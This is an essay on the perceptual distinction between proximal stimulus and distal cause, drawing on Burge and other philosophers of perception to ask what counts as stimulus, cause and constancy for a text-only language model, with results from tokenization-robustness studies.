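# Proximal stimulus and distal cause for a model whose only input is text

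## The distinction in perception and the question for a text-only model

The proximal stimulus is the input that reaches a system's receiving surface, such as the pattern of light on a retina. The distal cause is the thing or property in the environment that produced that input, such as the tree that reflected the light. Psychologists of perception separate the two because the light reaching the eye changes when the viewer moves or a cloud passes, while the tree stays the same and continues to look much the same. The philosopher Tyler Burge has argued that a creature begins to represent an objective world when things look stable to it in this way despite changes in the stimulus. A language model may receive only text, so it is unclear what, if anything, would be the proximal stimulus and the distal cause in its case.

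Size shows how far the proximal stimulus and the distal cause can come apart. Hornsey, Hibbard and Scarfe (2020), in *Size and shape constancy in consumer virtual reality*, give the relation between an object's height *h*, its distance *d* and the angle *θ* that it fills in the visual field:

tan *θ* = *h* / *d*

For a person 1.8 m tall standing 5 m away, *h*/*d* is 0.36 and the angle is 19.8 degrees. At 10 m the ratio falls to 0.18 and the angle to 10.2 degrees. The formula assumes the eye is level with the person's head or feet, but an eye at mid-height changes the angles by less than a degree. The image on the retina shrinks by about half, yet the person does not appear to have shrunk.

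Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a distal thing or property as the same despite large changes in the proximal stimulus. Size constancy is one case. A shirt also looks the same colour when the lighting changes, and a plate looks round from the side. Hearing has constancies too. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, the philosophers Adams and Maher give the example of music that seems to stay at the same volume as a listener walks away from the speaker. The capacity is rarely perfect. When Hornsey and colleagues asked people in virtual reality headsets to adjust the size of a virtual ball until it matched a tennis ball in their hand, they allowed for distance, but by less than the geometry requires.

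Recovering a height from the angle requires the distance, since *h* = *d* tan *θ*. In *The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages*, Millard, Sperandio and Chouinard (2025) tested how well people account for distance when the retinal image stays the same size. Twenty people judged a blue ring on a screen at one of ten distances, from about 2 to 6 m. The researchers enlarged the ring with distance so that it always filled 4.28 degrees, making it about 15 cm across at the nearest position and 44 cm at the farthest. Participants also judged afterimages, the patches of colour that linger after someone stares at a bright shape. With both eyes open, their judgements of both rings and afterimages followed the geometry. With one eye covered, or in complete darkness, their judgements of afterimages departed further from it than their judgements of real rings did. Because the retinal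 image was the same size on every trial, its size cannot explain why a far ring looked larger than a near one. Viewers must also use cues to distance, such as perspective and the inward turn of the two eyes.

The rings also illustrate underdetermination, which means that many different distal causes could have produced the same proximal stimulus. The formula has two unknowns, size and distance, and the eye supplies only the angle. A man of 1.8 m at 5 m fills the same angle as a toddler of 90 cm at 2.5 m or a statue of 3.6 m at 10 m, and so do infinitely many other combinations of size and distance. Shape is also underdetermined. Adams and Maher describe a person who walks around a square table and sees one square table throughout, although a table of some other shape could have produced any single one of the retinal images, and a table that kept changing shape could have produced the whole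 series.

On Burge's account, vision settles such cases through what he calls formation principles. These are automatic, unconscious, law-like transitions from an ambiguous pattern of light to a definite perception, and they favour some possible causes over others. They work because animals live in environments with certain regularities. Tables, for example, rarely stretch as one walks past them. Nobody applies the principles as rules, and nothing in the visual system represents them. Burge compares them to Kepler's laws, which planets follow without representing them. The principles also lead to a characteristic kind of mistake. An Ames room is a crooked room built so that, from one peephole, it sends the eye the same light as a rectangular room. People at the peephole see a rectangular room, even though their visual systems are working as usual. As Coliva (2012) reports in a discussion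 of Burge, the difference between accurate perception and illusion often lies in what actually produced a given type of stimulation.

### Burge's threshold

Burge set out the account in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that he wanted to find the necessary and sufficient conditions for objective psychological reference of any kind, not only perception. Much of twentieth-century philosophy had set those conditions high, requiring language or a grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are. Burge set them low enough for newborn infants and some arthropods to meet. On his account, a creature needs perception, which differs from mere sensing because it involves constancy.

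Burge states this more strongly in some places than in others. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that constancies are "certainly sufficient" for perception and that Burge only conjectures that they are necessary. Adams and Maher quote, from the same page of the book, an unqualified statement that they are both sufficient and necessary. The cautious reading is safer because Burge writes elsewhere in the book that he is "inclined to believe" that perception requires constancies. For an unfamiliar kind of system, the claim of sufficiency matters more, because it could establish that the system perceives.

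Constancy is supposed to explain the difference between perception and the mere registration of information. Burge (2014) says in *Reply to Block* that the earliest states in a sensory system correlate with features of the environment, are partly caused by them, and even have the function of correlating with them. But these states lack accuracy conditions, that is, conditions under which they would be right or wrong about something. In an example from Adams and Maher, the fossil thigh bone of a Megalosaurus carries information about the size and shape of the original bone, but only the person who studies the fossil can be mistaken about them. In Burge's view, an amoeba's sensitivity to light is closer to the fossil than to human sight. Saying that the amoeba represents light, and represents it correctly when light is there, would explain nothing about the amoeba that its chemistry doesn't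 already explain.

No single pattern of light is common to all the occasions on which a viewer sees a square table as square. These occasions share the table's shape, so a psychologist who wants to explain the viewer's state has to mention that shape. The psychologist must then also explain the occasions on which the viewer sees a square that is not there, and so has to distinguish accurate perception from error.

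Burge distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. In an interview (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done." An animal that is alarmed about predators too often is frequently wrong, but it might benefit if the false alarms made it stronger and more agile.

Perception, on this view, is also always of particular things. A perceptual state has one element that picks out an individual and another that attributes a property or kind to it, so its form resembles "that F", as in "that red ball". Either element can fail, since there may be no ball, or the ball may be orange. The state is an accurate perception of this ball only if this ball, and not just an exact duplicate in the next room, is among its causes. Perception attributes a narrow range of properties, covering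 shape, colour, motion, texture and perhaps a few such as danger and food. Burge's example of something that creatures can represent only with concepts is economic recession. He later worked out a formal semantics for perceptual states in *Perception* (Burge, 2022).

Other philosophers dispute Burge's threshold for perception from both sides. The salmon crosses thousands of miles of sea and finds its home stream largely by smell, but Burge denies that it perceives the stream, because no known state of its olfactory system fixes both the direction and the distance of anything. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this requirement is too strict, because the fish picks a stable odour out of a shifting mixture and takes it as a sign of one place. Adams and Maher think Burge's threshold is too low. They argue that a mechanism that gives one response to many inputs is still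 only responding, and that getting something right takes more than that. A sentence, like a smell in the water, has no geometry from which a reader could compute where its subject is, so anyone who agrees with Burge about the salmon has reason to be wary of text as well. If Adams and Maher are right, even a flawless constancy in a language model would leave open whether the model represents anything.

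### A system that receives only text

A language model is a neural network, a computational system governed by a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. It takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers. Its context is the sequence of tokens it is currently processing, including its own earlier output. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers, mixing in information from other tokens at each layer. The list for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where this mixing allows the model to connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far, written P(token*ᵢ*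 | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". Pretraining adjusts the weights to improve these predictions, using up to trillions of words of text and code. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, until it behaves as a conversational assistant.

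*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls models text-bound if their inputs, outputs and training, apart from human feedback, consist entirely of text. Many current models also take images. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 33 such models with 253 experiments on perceptual constancy. The terms "proximal stimulus" and "distal cause" carry over from vision to these models fairly easily, since a picture is at least something like a retinal image. They are harder to apply to a model, or a use of a model, in which all the input is text.

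*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) discusses a related question, whether a thinker must be able to sense, and traces the dispute back through Hume and Aquinas to Aristotle. The question about proximal stimuli and distal causes is narrower, and one can ask it without deciding whether language models think. If constancy marks the start of objective representation, what would vary and what would stay fixed for a system that receives only text?

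Suppose someone types to a chatbot, "The bridge by the mill has been closed since Monday." The model receives a sequence of tokens, and there are three candidates for the distal object. The first is the world the text describes, here a bridge and its closure. The second is whoever wrote the words in the context and, further back, the many people whose writing went into the training. The third is the conversation partner, the person now typing, who has some purpose in mentioning the bridge and may only be passing on someone else's words. Text also underdetermines its distal cause, since the same sentence could have come from a stranded commuter, a novelist, a liar or a student practising English.

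The wording can change in at least three ways while something arguably stays the same. Paraphrase and translation change the words but keep the content, as when "They shut the mill bridge on Monday" or a French version replaces the original. A change of perspective presents the same event from a different point of view. For example, the engineer writes "I closed it yesterday" and a resident, a week later, writes "they closed it last Monday". A change of name uses a different expression for the same thing, so "the bridge by the mill" becomes "the old crossing" or "it". Linguists call the relation between such expressions coreference. Each kind of change gives the model different tokens, so each can be compared to the walk around the table, although a response can stay the same for reasons unrelated to constancy.

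The comparison is limited because Burge's sufficiency claim is about constancies in a sensory system, and whether a stream of tokens counts as sensory input is open to dispute. A text-only model could therefore show something very like constancy without his claim strictly applying to it. It would still be worth knowing whether such a model kept track of one thing through changes in its input, and what that thing was.

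Little published work frames the question in these terms. The closest is *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, in which Yetman (2025) argues that human writing carries enough information about the world to serve as a perceptual signal, as light and sound do, for a system with the right receptivity, and that recent language models have that receptivity. Yetman does not conclude that these models perceive. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the lists of numbers inside a text-trained model are ever about things in the world, such as dogs or elections. They look for the answer in the information those numbers carry and in the training that selected them. This approach belongs more to the theory of mental content than to the study of the senses. Anyone who wants to know what is proximal and what is distal for a text-only model has to combine work on perception,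 mental content and language models.

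## What separates constancy from mere stability

A system can give the same response to different inputs without doing anything much like seeing a square table as square from every side. A program that converts text to lower case turns "THE BRIDGE IS CLOSED" and "The Bridge Is Closed" into the same string. A thermometer that averages a hundred readings a second shows a steady 18 degrees even though the voltage in its sensor jitters. A program that prints "yes" whatever anyone types is more stable than either of these.

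The usual textbook definition of perceptual constancy, as the philosopher Jonathan Cohen gives it in *Perceptual Constancy*, is stability in perceptual response across a range of perceptual conditions. Research on frogs suggests that this definition leaves out what the response depends on. In a summary that Adams and Maher quote, the philosopher Peter Schulte describes how scientists around 1960 found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually don't try to feed when a large, distant object casts a small image on the retina, but do when a small, close object casts a large one. Their feeding depends more on the size of the object than on the size of the image.

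The frog gives one response to different images, and it also gives different responses to similar images when the objects differ. The lower-case program does only the first. It turns "Polish" and "polish" into the same word, which removes the distinction between the nationality and shoe polish.

### Seeing the change as well as the sameness

Cohen objects that the textbook definition, read literally, has no instances, because perceptual responses are not actually constant even in the standard cases. A plain coffee cup half in shadow looks the same colour all over, but the viewer also sees where the shadow begins, which would be impossible if the lit and shaded parts produced the same response. Two telephone poles at 1 m and 100 m look the same height, but anyone can tell that the nearer one takes up more of the view.

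The viewer registers both a likeness and a difference in colour between the two halves of the cup, and can often attend to either. Cohen therefore also rejects the view that the halves look approximately the same colour, because it combines the likeness and the difference into a single intermediate degree of similarity.

Cohen's best evidence is an experiment that Arend and Reeves published in 1986. Observers looked at two patchworks of simulated coloured paper on a monitor, each under a different simulated daylight, and adjusted a patch in one until it matched a patch in the other. Arend and Reeves asked the same observers sometimes to match hue and saturation (how vivid a colour is), and sometimes to make the patch look as if it were "cut from the same piece of paper" as the other. The *Table of Color Constancy Indices and Experimental Methods*, which collects results from many such studies,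 lists average constancy as 0.20 for the first instruction and 0.52 for the second. A score of 1 means the observer chose exactly the light that the same paper would reflect under the other daylight, and 0 means the observer made no allowance for the lighting. The instruction therefore strongly affected whether people matched the light or the paper, even though they could see the difference in lighting throughout.

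There were only three observers, and even on the paper task they made only about half the full allowance. They may also have worked out what the paper ought to look like instead of seeing it. That would matter because, as Brown (2021) points out, colour constancy arguably cannot be perceptual if it arises merely through judgement. Cohen's review suggests that judgement does not fully explain constancy. Goldfish and honeybees have colour constancy, and human infants acquire it somewhere between 9 and 20 weeks of age. People also show it for objects whose colours they have had no chance to learn. But familiarity with common fruits and vegetables improves it, so Cohen concludes that several mechanisms contribute, some more cognitive than others. Perceiving and judging would be even harder to separate in a language model, since the same network processes the wording and supplies the background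 knowledge.

### Discounting the light

How could a system respond to the paper when all it receives is the light? Vision scientists treat this as an inverse problem, which means working back from an effect to the causes that combined to produce it. Leaving hue aside, the light that reaches the eye from a surface is

*L* = *E* × *R*

where *E* is the amount of light falling on the surface and *R* is its reflectance, the proportion it sends back. A white surface has a reflectance near 1 and a black one near 0. The eye receives only *L*, which underdetermines *E* and *R* just as the visual angle underdetermines size and distance.

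In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar works through a simple solution to the problem. Two surfaces fill the view, a white one (A) with a reflectance of 1 and a mid-grey one (B) with a reflectance of 0.5. The visual system treats the brightest patch as white and judges everything else in proportion. In effect, it takes the largest *L* as its estimate of *E* and divides every *L* by it.

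| Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Estimated reflectance of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | 0.67 and 1 |

The lighting halves between the first row and the second, and the estimates stay correct. The value 3 appears in both rows, from the grey surface in the first and the white surface in the second, and the rule gets both right. A system that responded to each value of *L* separately would have to get one of them wrong.

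The same thing happens with hue. Oxford University Press' *Essay 5.3 Color Constancy in the Lab* describes a green patch under reddish light that excites the eye's three types of cone by 100 units each, exactly as a grey patch does under white light. The green patch looks grey when seen alone but green when surrounded by patches of other colours.

In the third row the lighting is uneven, and the rule fails. B looks white and A looks greyish, although neither surface has changed. The rule works only where the lighting is uniform and something in view is white. Cohen lists several of the many proposed alternatives, including treating the middle lightness value in a scene as grey and estimating the lighting from shadows and from reflections between surfaces. Bayesian models replace a fixed rule with probabilities. They first pick the most probable lighting, given the light received and how common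 each kind of lighting is, and then pick the most probable surfaces in the same way. Like Burge's formation principles, all of these methods rely on regularities in the world and can produce illusions when those regularities don't hold.

The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz called this "discounting the illuminant", but the visual system can still keep its estimate of the lighting. Under Balthazar's rule, the system has an estimate of *E* as soon as it finds the brightest patch, and nothing prevents it from keeping that estimate. Cohen also describes a family of models that have to keep it. These models check whether a change in lighting could explain the difference between two signals, without ever calculating a surface's colour separately. When both values in the table halve, dimmer light would explain the change, so such a system can treat the surfaces as unchanged. In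 support of these models, Cohen cites experiments in which people successfully matched the lighting of two scenes when asked to. Discounting is therefore best understood as separating a signal into the feature of interest and the conditions that altered it.

An experiment by the psychologist Gilchrist shows how much this separation matters. People looked at a light grey chip in a shadowed area and chose the best match from 16 chips in a brightly lit area next to it. Gilchrist hid or revealed the wider scene to make the border between the two areas look like either a change of surface or the edge of a shadow. The experiment measured contrast, the effect of a patch's surroundings on how light it appears, when the border looked like a change of surface, and constancy when it looked like a shadow's edge. The effect was far larger in the constancy condition. The border was the same in both conditions,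 so the choice of chip must have depended on what the border appeared to be.

### What Burge excludes

Burge's threshold for objective representation is perceptual constancy, so he needs to exclude simpler kinds of stability, such as filtering noise out of a signal. He grants that a filter may help an animal keep track of its surroundings. But as Adams and Maher explain his view, perception separates what happens on the sensory surface from what that indicates about the environment, which Burge calls objectification. A filter only produces a cleaner version of its input, so scientists can explain its output, like the amoeba's response to light, without mentioning accuracy or error.

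*Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies*, a talk by Burge (2017), described the boundary between constancies and lower-level invariances as "ragged, unsharp, but deep". Balthazar's rule, which divides every value by the largest, shows why it is unsharp. Audio software does the same arithmetic when it adjusts the volume of a recording so that the loudest moment reaches a set level, and nobody considers this perception. Any difference therefore has to come from what the results are used for. If an animal used them to find ripe fruit under changing light, they would serve as estimates of surface colour, which could be wrong.

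Schulte has also argued that the standard definitions are neither clear nor substantive enough to settle the dispute over Burge's threshold, and that a better account has to start by looking more closely at the paradigm examples. One example he has used, which Balthazar discusses, is a toad hunting worms. Certain cells in the toad's brain respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image on the retina is 2 degrees or 32 degrees high. By the formula for visual angle, the object is about 29 cm away in the first case and less than 2 cm away in the second. In Balthazar's summary, Schulte says that constancy states track a property, staying the same as long as the property does, even though conditions inside or outside the animal alter the stimulation. The tracking requirement rules out the program that always prints "yes", since its output has no connection with any property. It doesn't obviously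 rule out the thermometer, which tracks air temperature through fluctuations in its own circuits. To exclude the thermometer, one would have to appeal to the kind of separation involved in discounting, or to Burge's point about explanation.

Burge's definition is also ambiguous. He defines constancies as capacities to represent something "as the same" despite changes in stimulation, and Green, in *Structure Constancy*, distinguishes two things this could mean. Weak constancy is attributing the same property on two occasions, as when someone sees a red car on Monday and a red car on Tuesday without comparing them. Strong constancy also requires representing that the property is shared or has persisted. Green's example is watching a friend walk towards a café table. Her arms and legs bend and her outline keeps changing, but her body seems to keep the same structure, with the same parts joined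 in the same places.

The difference between constancy and stability matters a good deal for a reader of text. After "The bridge by the mill is closed" and "You can't cross at the mill", a model might represent a closed bridge both times without representing that the two sentences report the same closure. A count based on those representations would then give two closed bridges instead of one.

Green also offers a way to compare how much an input changes with how much the response to it changes. In a set of drawings, one figure has its limbs in a new pose and another has its joints in the wrong places. The new pose differs more from the original drawing when the two are compared point by point, but the misplaced joints look like the bigger change to Green. This is one person's impression, and familiarity with human bodies might explain it. Green therefore also cites work with unfamiliar shapes,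 where the experimenters made the low-level changes essentially equal.

### An objection from Haugeland

Even a complete account of constancy might not do what Burge wants it to. Adams and Maher draw their objection from the philosopher John Haugeland, who distinguished recognising something from merely responding to it. He held that recognition is always of some definite thing, whereas the same response could be described as a response to any of several things. Recognition, unlike a response, can also be mistaken.

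Adams and Maher's main example is shivering. Mammals shiver when their core temperature drops too far, and shivering has the function of indicating that drop. If an animal shivers without the drop, something has gone wrong, but on Burge's view shivering still doesn't represent anything. A constancy mechanism also has a function and can misfire. It differs in responding to something outside the body, but Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should turn a response into a representation. The image on the retina is as real as the table, so telling them apart is not the same as telling appearance from reality.

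They also don't think that variation in the stimulus separates constancy from mere stability. A sphere has the same outline from every side, but it would be odd to say that people visually represent cubes and not spheres. This example is weaker than the shivering one, because the image of a sphere still grows as the viewer approaches. It shows at most that a viewer can have the capacity for a constancy without always exercising it.

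Adams and Maher's other argument is that a system is subject to a standard of accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it falls short, even if it doesn't always do so. A constancy mechanism alone can't do this. Size constancy is usually incomplete, as it was for the people matching virtual balls to a tennis ball, and the mechanism has no way to correct it. They compare the mechanism to an open window. Someone may say that the window should be shut, but the window can't shut itself, so the standard comes from the speaker. A person who thinks "I should shut my mouth", by contrast, can act on the thought. A constancy mechanism might still belong to a larger system that can correct itself. They suggest vervet monkeys as a possible case, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

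A follower of Burge can answer that someone can be wrong without being able to correct the error. A person looking into an Ames room is wrong about its shape whether or not anything could change how it looks. Adams and Maher would say that this assumes the visual state is about the room. Neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, so it is safer to treat constancy as evidence of what a system responds to than as proof that it represents anything. The correction requirement may fit language models better than it fits vision, because a chatbot can withdraw an answer when a user objects. But the objection is also text, and the chatbot may be adjusting to the user rather than to the bridge.

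### Five tests for constancy

Cohen says no one yet has a general account of how responses must be similar, and across which changes, to count as constancy. Without one, the best available standard is a set of tests drawn from the clear cases.

1. The input varies widely while the response stays the same. The toad's response survives a sixteenfold change in the height of the image. In text, a change of capitals or a missing comma would be too small. "The bridge by the mill has been closed since Monday" and "No way over the river at the mill all week, sorry" are a fairer pair.

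2. The system discounts the varying condition but still registers it. A person sees the shadow on the cup as well as the colour of the cup. A model that gives the same answer about the bridge after an engineer's report and after a resident's complaint should also carry some trace of which one it read. Otherwise it may simply have lost the difference, as the lower-case program loses capitals.

3. The response changes when the distal feature changes, even if the input barely does. Inserting "not" into a long message about the bridge alters one word and reverses the situation. A harder version keeps the local input identical, as with the green and grey patches. "It's closed" means one thing after a question about the bridge and another after a question about the bakery.

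4. Errors are systematic, like illusions. Perfection is too much to ask, since, as Daoust (2021), in *Stability by Degrees*, emphasises, a long tradition in experimental psychology has found that stability comes in degrees and that what people perceive departs systematically from the physical facts. The errors also have to be of the right kind. Confusing "Polish" with "polish" is perfectly systematic, but it follows from a rule about letters. The brightest-is-white rule goes wrong when the lighting is uneven, because it depends on how lighting and surfaces usually combine to produce the light that reaches the eye.

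5. The response follows something in the environment and not a feature of the input. This is the hardest test to apply, because an input can contain constancies of its own. Balthazar points out that when the lighting halves, the light from A is still twice the light from B. A viewer who sees A as white might therefore be responding to the brightest patch of light, and not to a white surface. Uneven lighting pulls the two apart, and under Balthazar's rule the response goes with the light. A text has more of these internal constancies than a pattern of light does, since two paraphrases share a meaning as well as a subject, and a model could follow the meaning without following the bridge.

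## What the proximal stimulus of a language model is

A message to a chatbot takes three forms before the network processes it. It starts as a string of characters. A separate program called a tokenizer splits the string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up each number in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 2 7B). Each of these forms is a candidate for the proximal stimulus. A fourth candidate is the training corpus, the text the model learned from.

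The character string comes too early in the causal chain to be the proximal stimulus, because letters do not reach the network. The word "table" may arrive as a single number, which does not show that the word has five letters or begins with a t. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that a language model receives one-dimensional sequences of symbols, not the look of the page. It cannot see the letter c, although someone can tell it that a c is like a circle with a segment missing.

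The token sequence is the best match for the pattern of light on a retina. The embedding vectors come slightly too late to be the proximal stimulus. Each token always retrieves the same vector, so the vectors add no information to the sequence. But the table that holds them is part of the network, and training adjusted it along with the other weights, so retrieving a vector is more like a photoreceptor's response to light than like the light itself.

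The training corpus shapes the model's weights before a conversation begins. During the conversation, the weights stay fixed and the model receives only the context. The corpus explains why the model responds to that context as it does, much as an animal's ancestry explains why its visual system favours some interpretations of the light over others. The analogy is limited because an animal's ancestors encountered actual fruit and predators, and lived or died by the results, while the corpus reached the model as tokens, just as the context does. Pretraining also corrected the model's predictions only against further tokens. This is why *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* treats it as a serious challenge to explain how a text-bound model could represent anything except text.

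### One word, several inputs

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The program starts with single bytes, which for English amount to single characters. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats. To split new text, it applies the same merges in the same order, so it always splits a given string the same way.

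Other splits remain possible because the vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces. A string of *n* characters can be cut in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which comes to 32 for "bridge", and every cut whose pieces are all in the vocabulary is a valid tokenization. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the set of tokenizations of a string *x* as

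*T*(*x*) = { *t* : decode(*t*) = *x* }

where decoding means joining the pieces back together. A model *f* has tokenization invariance if *f*(*t*₁) ≈ *f*(*t*₂) for any two members of the set.

The word "table" can therefore arrive as one token, as "ta" and "ble", or as five single letters, and these three inputs have no token in common. A misspelling such as "tabel" also produces different tokens, but its tokenizations do not belong to *T*("table") because the letters have changed. Misspellings are common in ordinary use. Unusual splits of correctly spelled words come mostly from experimenters, although Ghosh and Jyothi note that they also arise when developers change a tokenizer after training.

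### How tokens differ from light on a retina

Tokens are discrete and free of noise, unlike light, which can dim by degrees, and photoreceptors, which fluctuate even when the light is steady. A word typed the same way twice gives exactly the same tokens. A filter of the kind Burge contrasts with constancy would have no noise to remove, unless typing errors count as noise.

Tokens are also already symbols in a human convention when the model receives them. The light from a table depends on the table's shape by the laws of optics, but English speakers could have used any other word for it. The model's vocabulary also reflects how people write, because it reserves single tokens for common sequences, whereas the retina has no special receptor for tables.

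Some researchers think that text leaves out too much for a model to sense language as people do. In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) gave models 50 labelled examples and asked them to sort new phrases by features such as a stray capital letter, a final punctuation mark or a rhyme. Six leading text-only models of the time averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and Lim conclude that such a model "perceives without sensing". But a stray capital changes the tokens, so that information reached the models. The highest score by any of the six on any task was 77.5%, on rhymes, even though text records sound only indirectly. The results are therefore better evidence of how those models used their input than of what it lacked.

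A third difference is that a model's output becomes part of its input. People change what reaches their eyes by moving, but their perceptions don't return to their eyes as light. A few paragraphs into a reply, the model may have caused most of its proximal stimulus. Whether it can distinguish its own words from someone else's is a separate question.

Text can still count as sensory input despite these differences. Chalmers separates three strands in the idea of sensing: input from the outside world, a rich kind of experience, and representation in an analog or picture-like format. He stipulates that any one of them is enough, to give his opponents the weakest version of the thesis that thought requires sensing. A stream of tokens from a user meets that standard because it is input from the outside world. A standard that required all three strands would also exclude unconscious perception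 in people.

### Burge's proximality principle

Taking the token sequence as the stimulus, we can ask how far it determines the model's internal state. For perception, Burge answers with what he calls the proximality principle, which Goldhaber (2019) quotes in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?* On this principle, if the perceiver's "antecedent psychological set" stays constant, the same type of proximal stimulation produces the same type of perceptual state, unless something malfunctions or interferes. In Goldhaber's example, exactly the same light reaches someone in a desert whether they are looking at an oasis or a mirage. The principle implies that they are in the same type of perceptual state both times, though only the perception of the oasis is accurate.

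For a language model, the principle is almost a description of the machinery:

*H* = *F*(*W*, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*)

Here *H* is the set of hidden states, *W* the weights and *t*₁ to *tₙ* the tokens in the context. If the weights stay fixed, the same tokens produce the same hidden states. Chatbots can still give different answers to the same question, usually because the system picks each new token at random from the model's probabilities after the hidden states have been computed. Computers may also round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which would count as interference in Burge's sense.

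The stimulus can be the whole context, with the weights as background. Or it can be just the newest token, in which case the background also includes the states the model has already computed for earlier tokens, much as a listener takes in each word in light of the words before it. The principle holds either way, but the first division is simpler and suits experiments in which researchers change the whole context at once.

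This close fit is not evidence of perception, since a thermometer satisfies the principle too. But it does mean that if a prankster writes that an open bridge is closed, the model's hidden states are the same as if a resident had truthfully written those words in the same context. If the model represents the bridge at all, it makes what Burge calls a brute error in the prankster's case, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as an error that involves no malfunction or misuse of a capacity.

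Burge uses the principle to argue against disjunctivism, the view that successful perceptions and illusions differ in kind. Goldhaber thinks the principle is too weak to support that argument. On Goldhaber's view, psychologists can class the two desert states together while a theory of knowledge separates them, because only the person looking at the real oasis is in a position to know that it is there. Likewise, a model whose hidden states are identical in two cases computes the same thing in both, but it may be right in only one of them.

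### What happens when the split changes

Because the weights are fixed, experimenters can change how a text is split and hold everything else constant. Zheng and colleagues did this with three models trained as conversational assistants, using 20 standard benchmarks on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

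| Languages | Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| English | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| English | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| 27 languages | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 27 languages | Qwen3 8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| 27 languages | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

The English results are surprisingly good, given that the models saw almost only standard splits in training. The drop for Llama 3.1 8B between the two studies suggests that its stability depends on the language, although the tasks also differed. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Unusual splits also turn a text into more tokens, but most of the loss remained when they used only splits within 5% of the standard length, so the token boundaries themselves must matter.

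Random splits reduced performance somewhat less in larger models. On a reading task, the loss was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and 10.8% for one with 14 billion. Training Qwen3 8B on many different splits of the same English examples raised its accuracy on random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%. Its accuracy on standard splits also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the gap between them did not narrow.

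Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their performance when they wrote out an answer than when they picked one from a list. They suggest that the model's own output helps because it comes in standard tokens and soon becomes part of the context. Ghosh and Jyothi instead found larger losses on written answers, so the suggestion needs more support.

Unusual splits still affect the models. Zheng and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat an unusually split word and correct any typing errors. The pretrained version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the assistant version 92.0%. The researchers then showed each version a misspelled word next to the correct word in an unusual split, and asked which was misspelled. The pretrained version scored 48.2% and the assistant version 55.8%, both close to chance. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models take an unusual split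 for a misspelling.

A chance score could also mean that the models were bad at the task, so the way pretrained models write is better evidence. After a question split into single characters, one pretrained model began its answer "I aam glade tio hear", as if it were continuing a text full of mistakes. The assistants replied fluently. Their training separates the user's turn from the reply with special markers, which seems to keep the reply from copying the question's style. When the researchers trained a small model without those markers, the share of common English words in its replies to such questions fell from 79% to 7%.

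Some unusual splits even improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when words were split into single characters, and 66.5% of the time with its usual tokenization. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left, as its tokenizer does.

### From pieces to words

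Early layers of the network combine the pieces of a word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally single tokens into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the vectors in Llama 2 7B's input table. By the middle layers, the closest vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases, and in about 40% of cases for misspelled words.

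Many longer words have no token of their own, so there is no vector to compare them with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state from the last piece into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. The model produced the correct word up to 64% of the time, but for 23% of the words, no layer's hidden state worked. A probe could distinguish real words from shuffled pieces of words with 89% accuracy at the last piece, but only 61% at the piece before it. The model evidently does more than track which pieces tend to occur together.

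An intervention showed that the assembled word affects what the model does next. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked the model for their capitals, which it gave correctly 88% of the time. They then cancelled the few updates to the hidden state that carried the whole name, and accuracy fell to 41%. Cancelling the same number of randomly chosen updates reduced it only to 74%.

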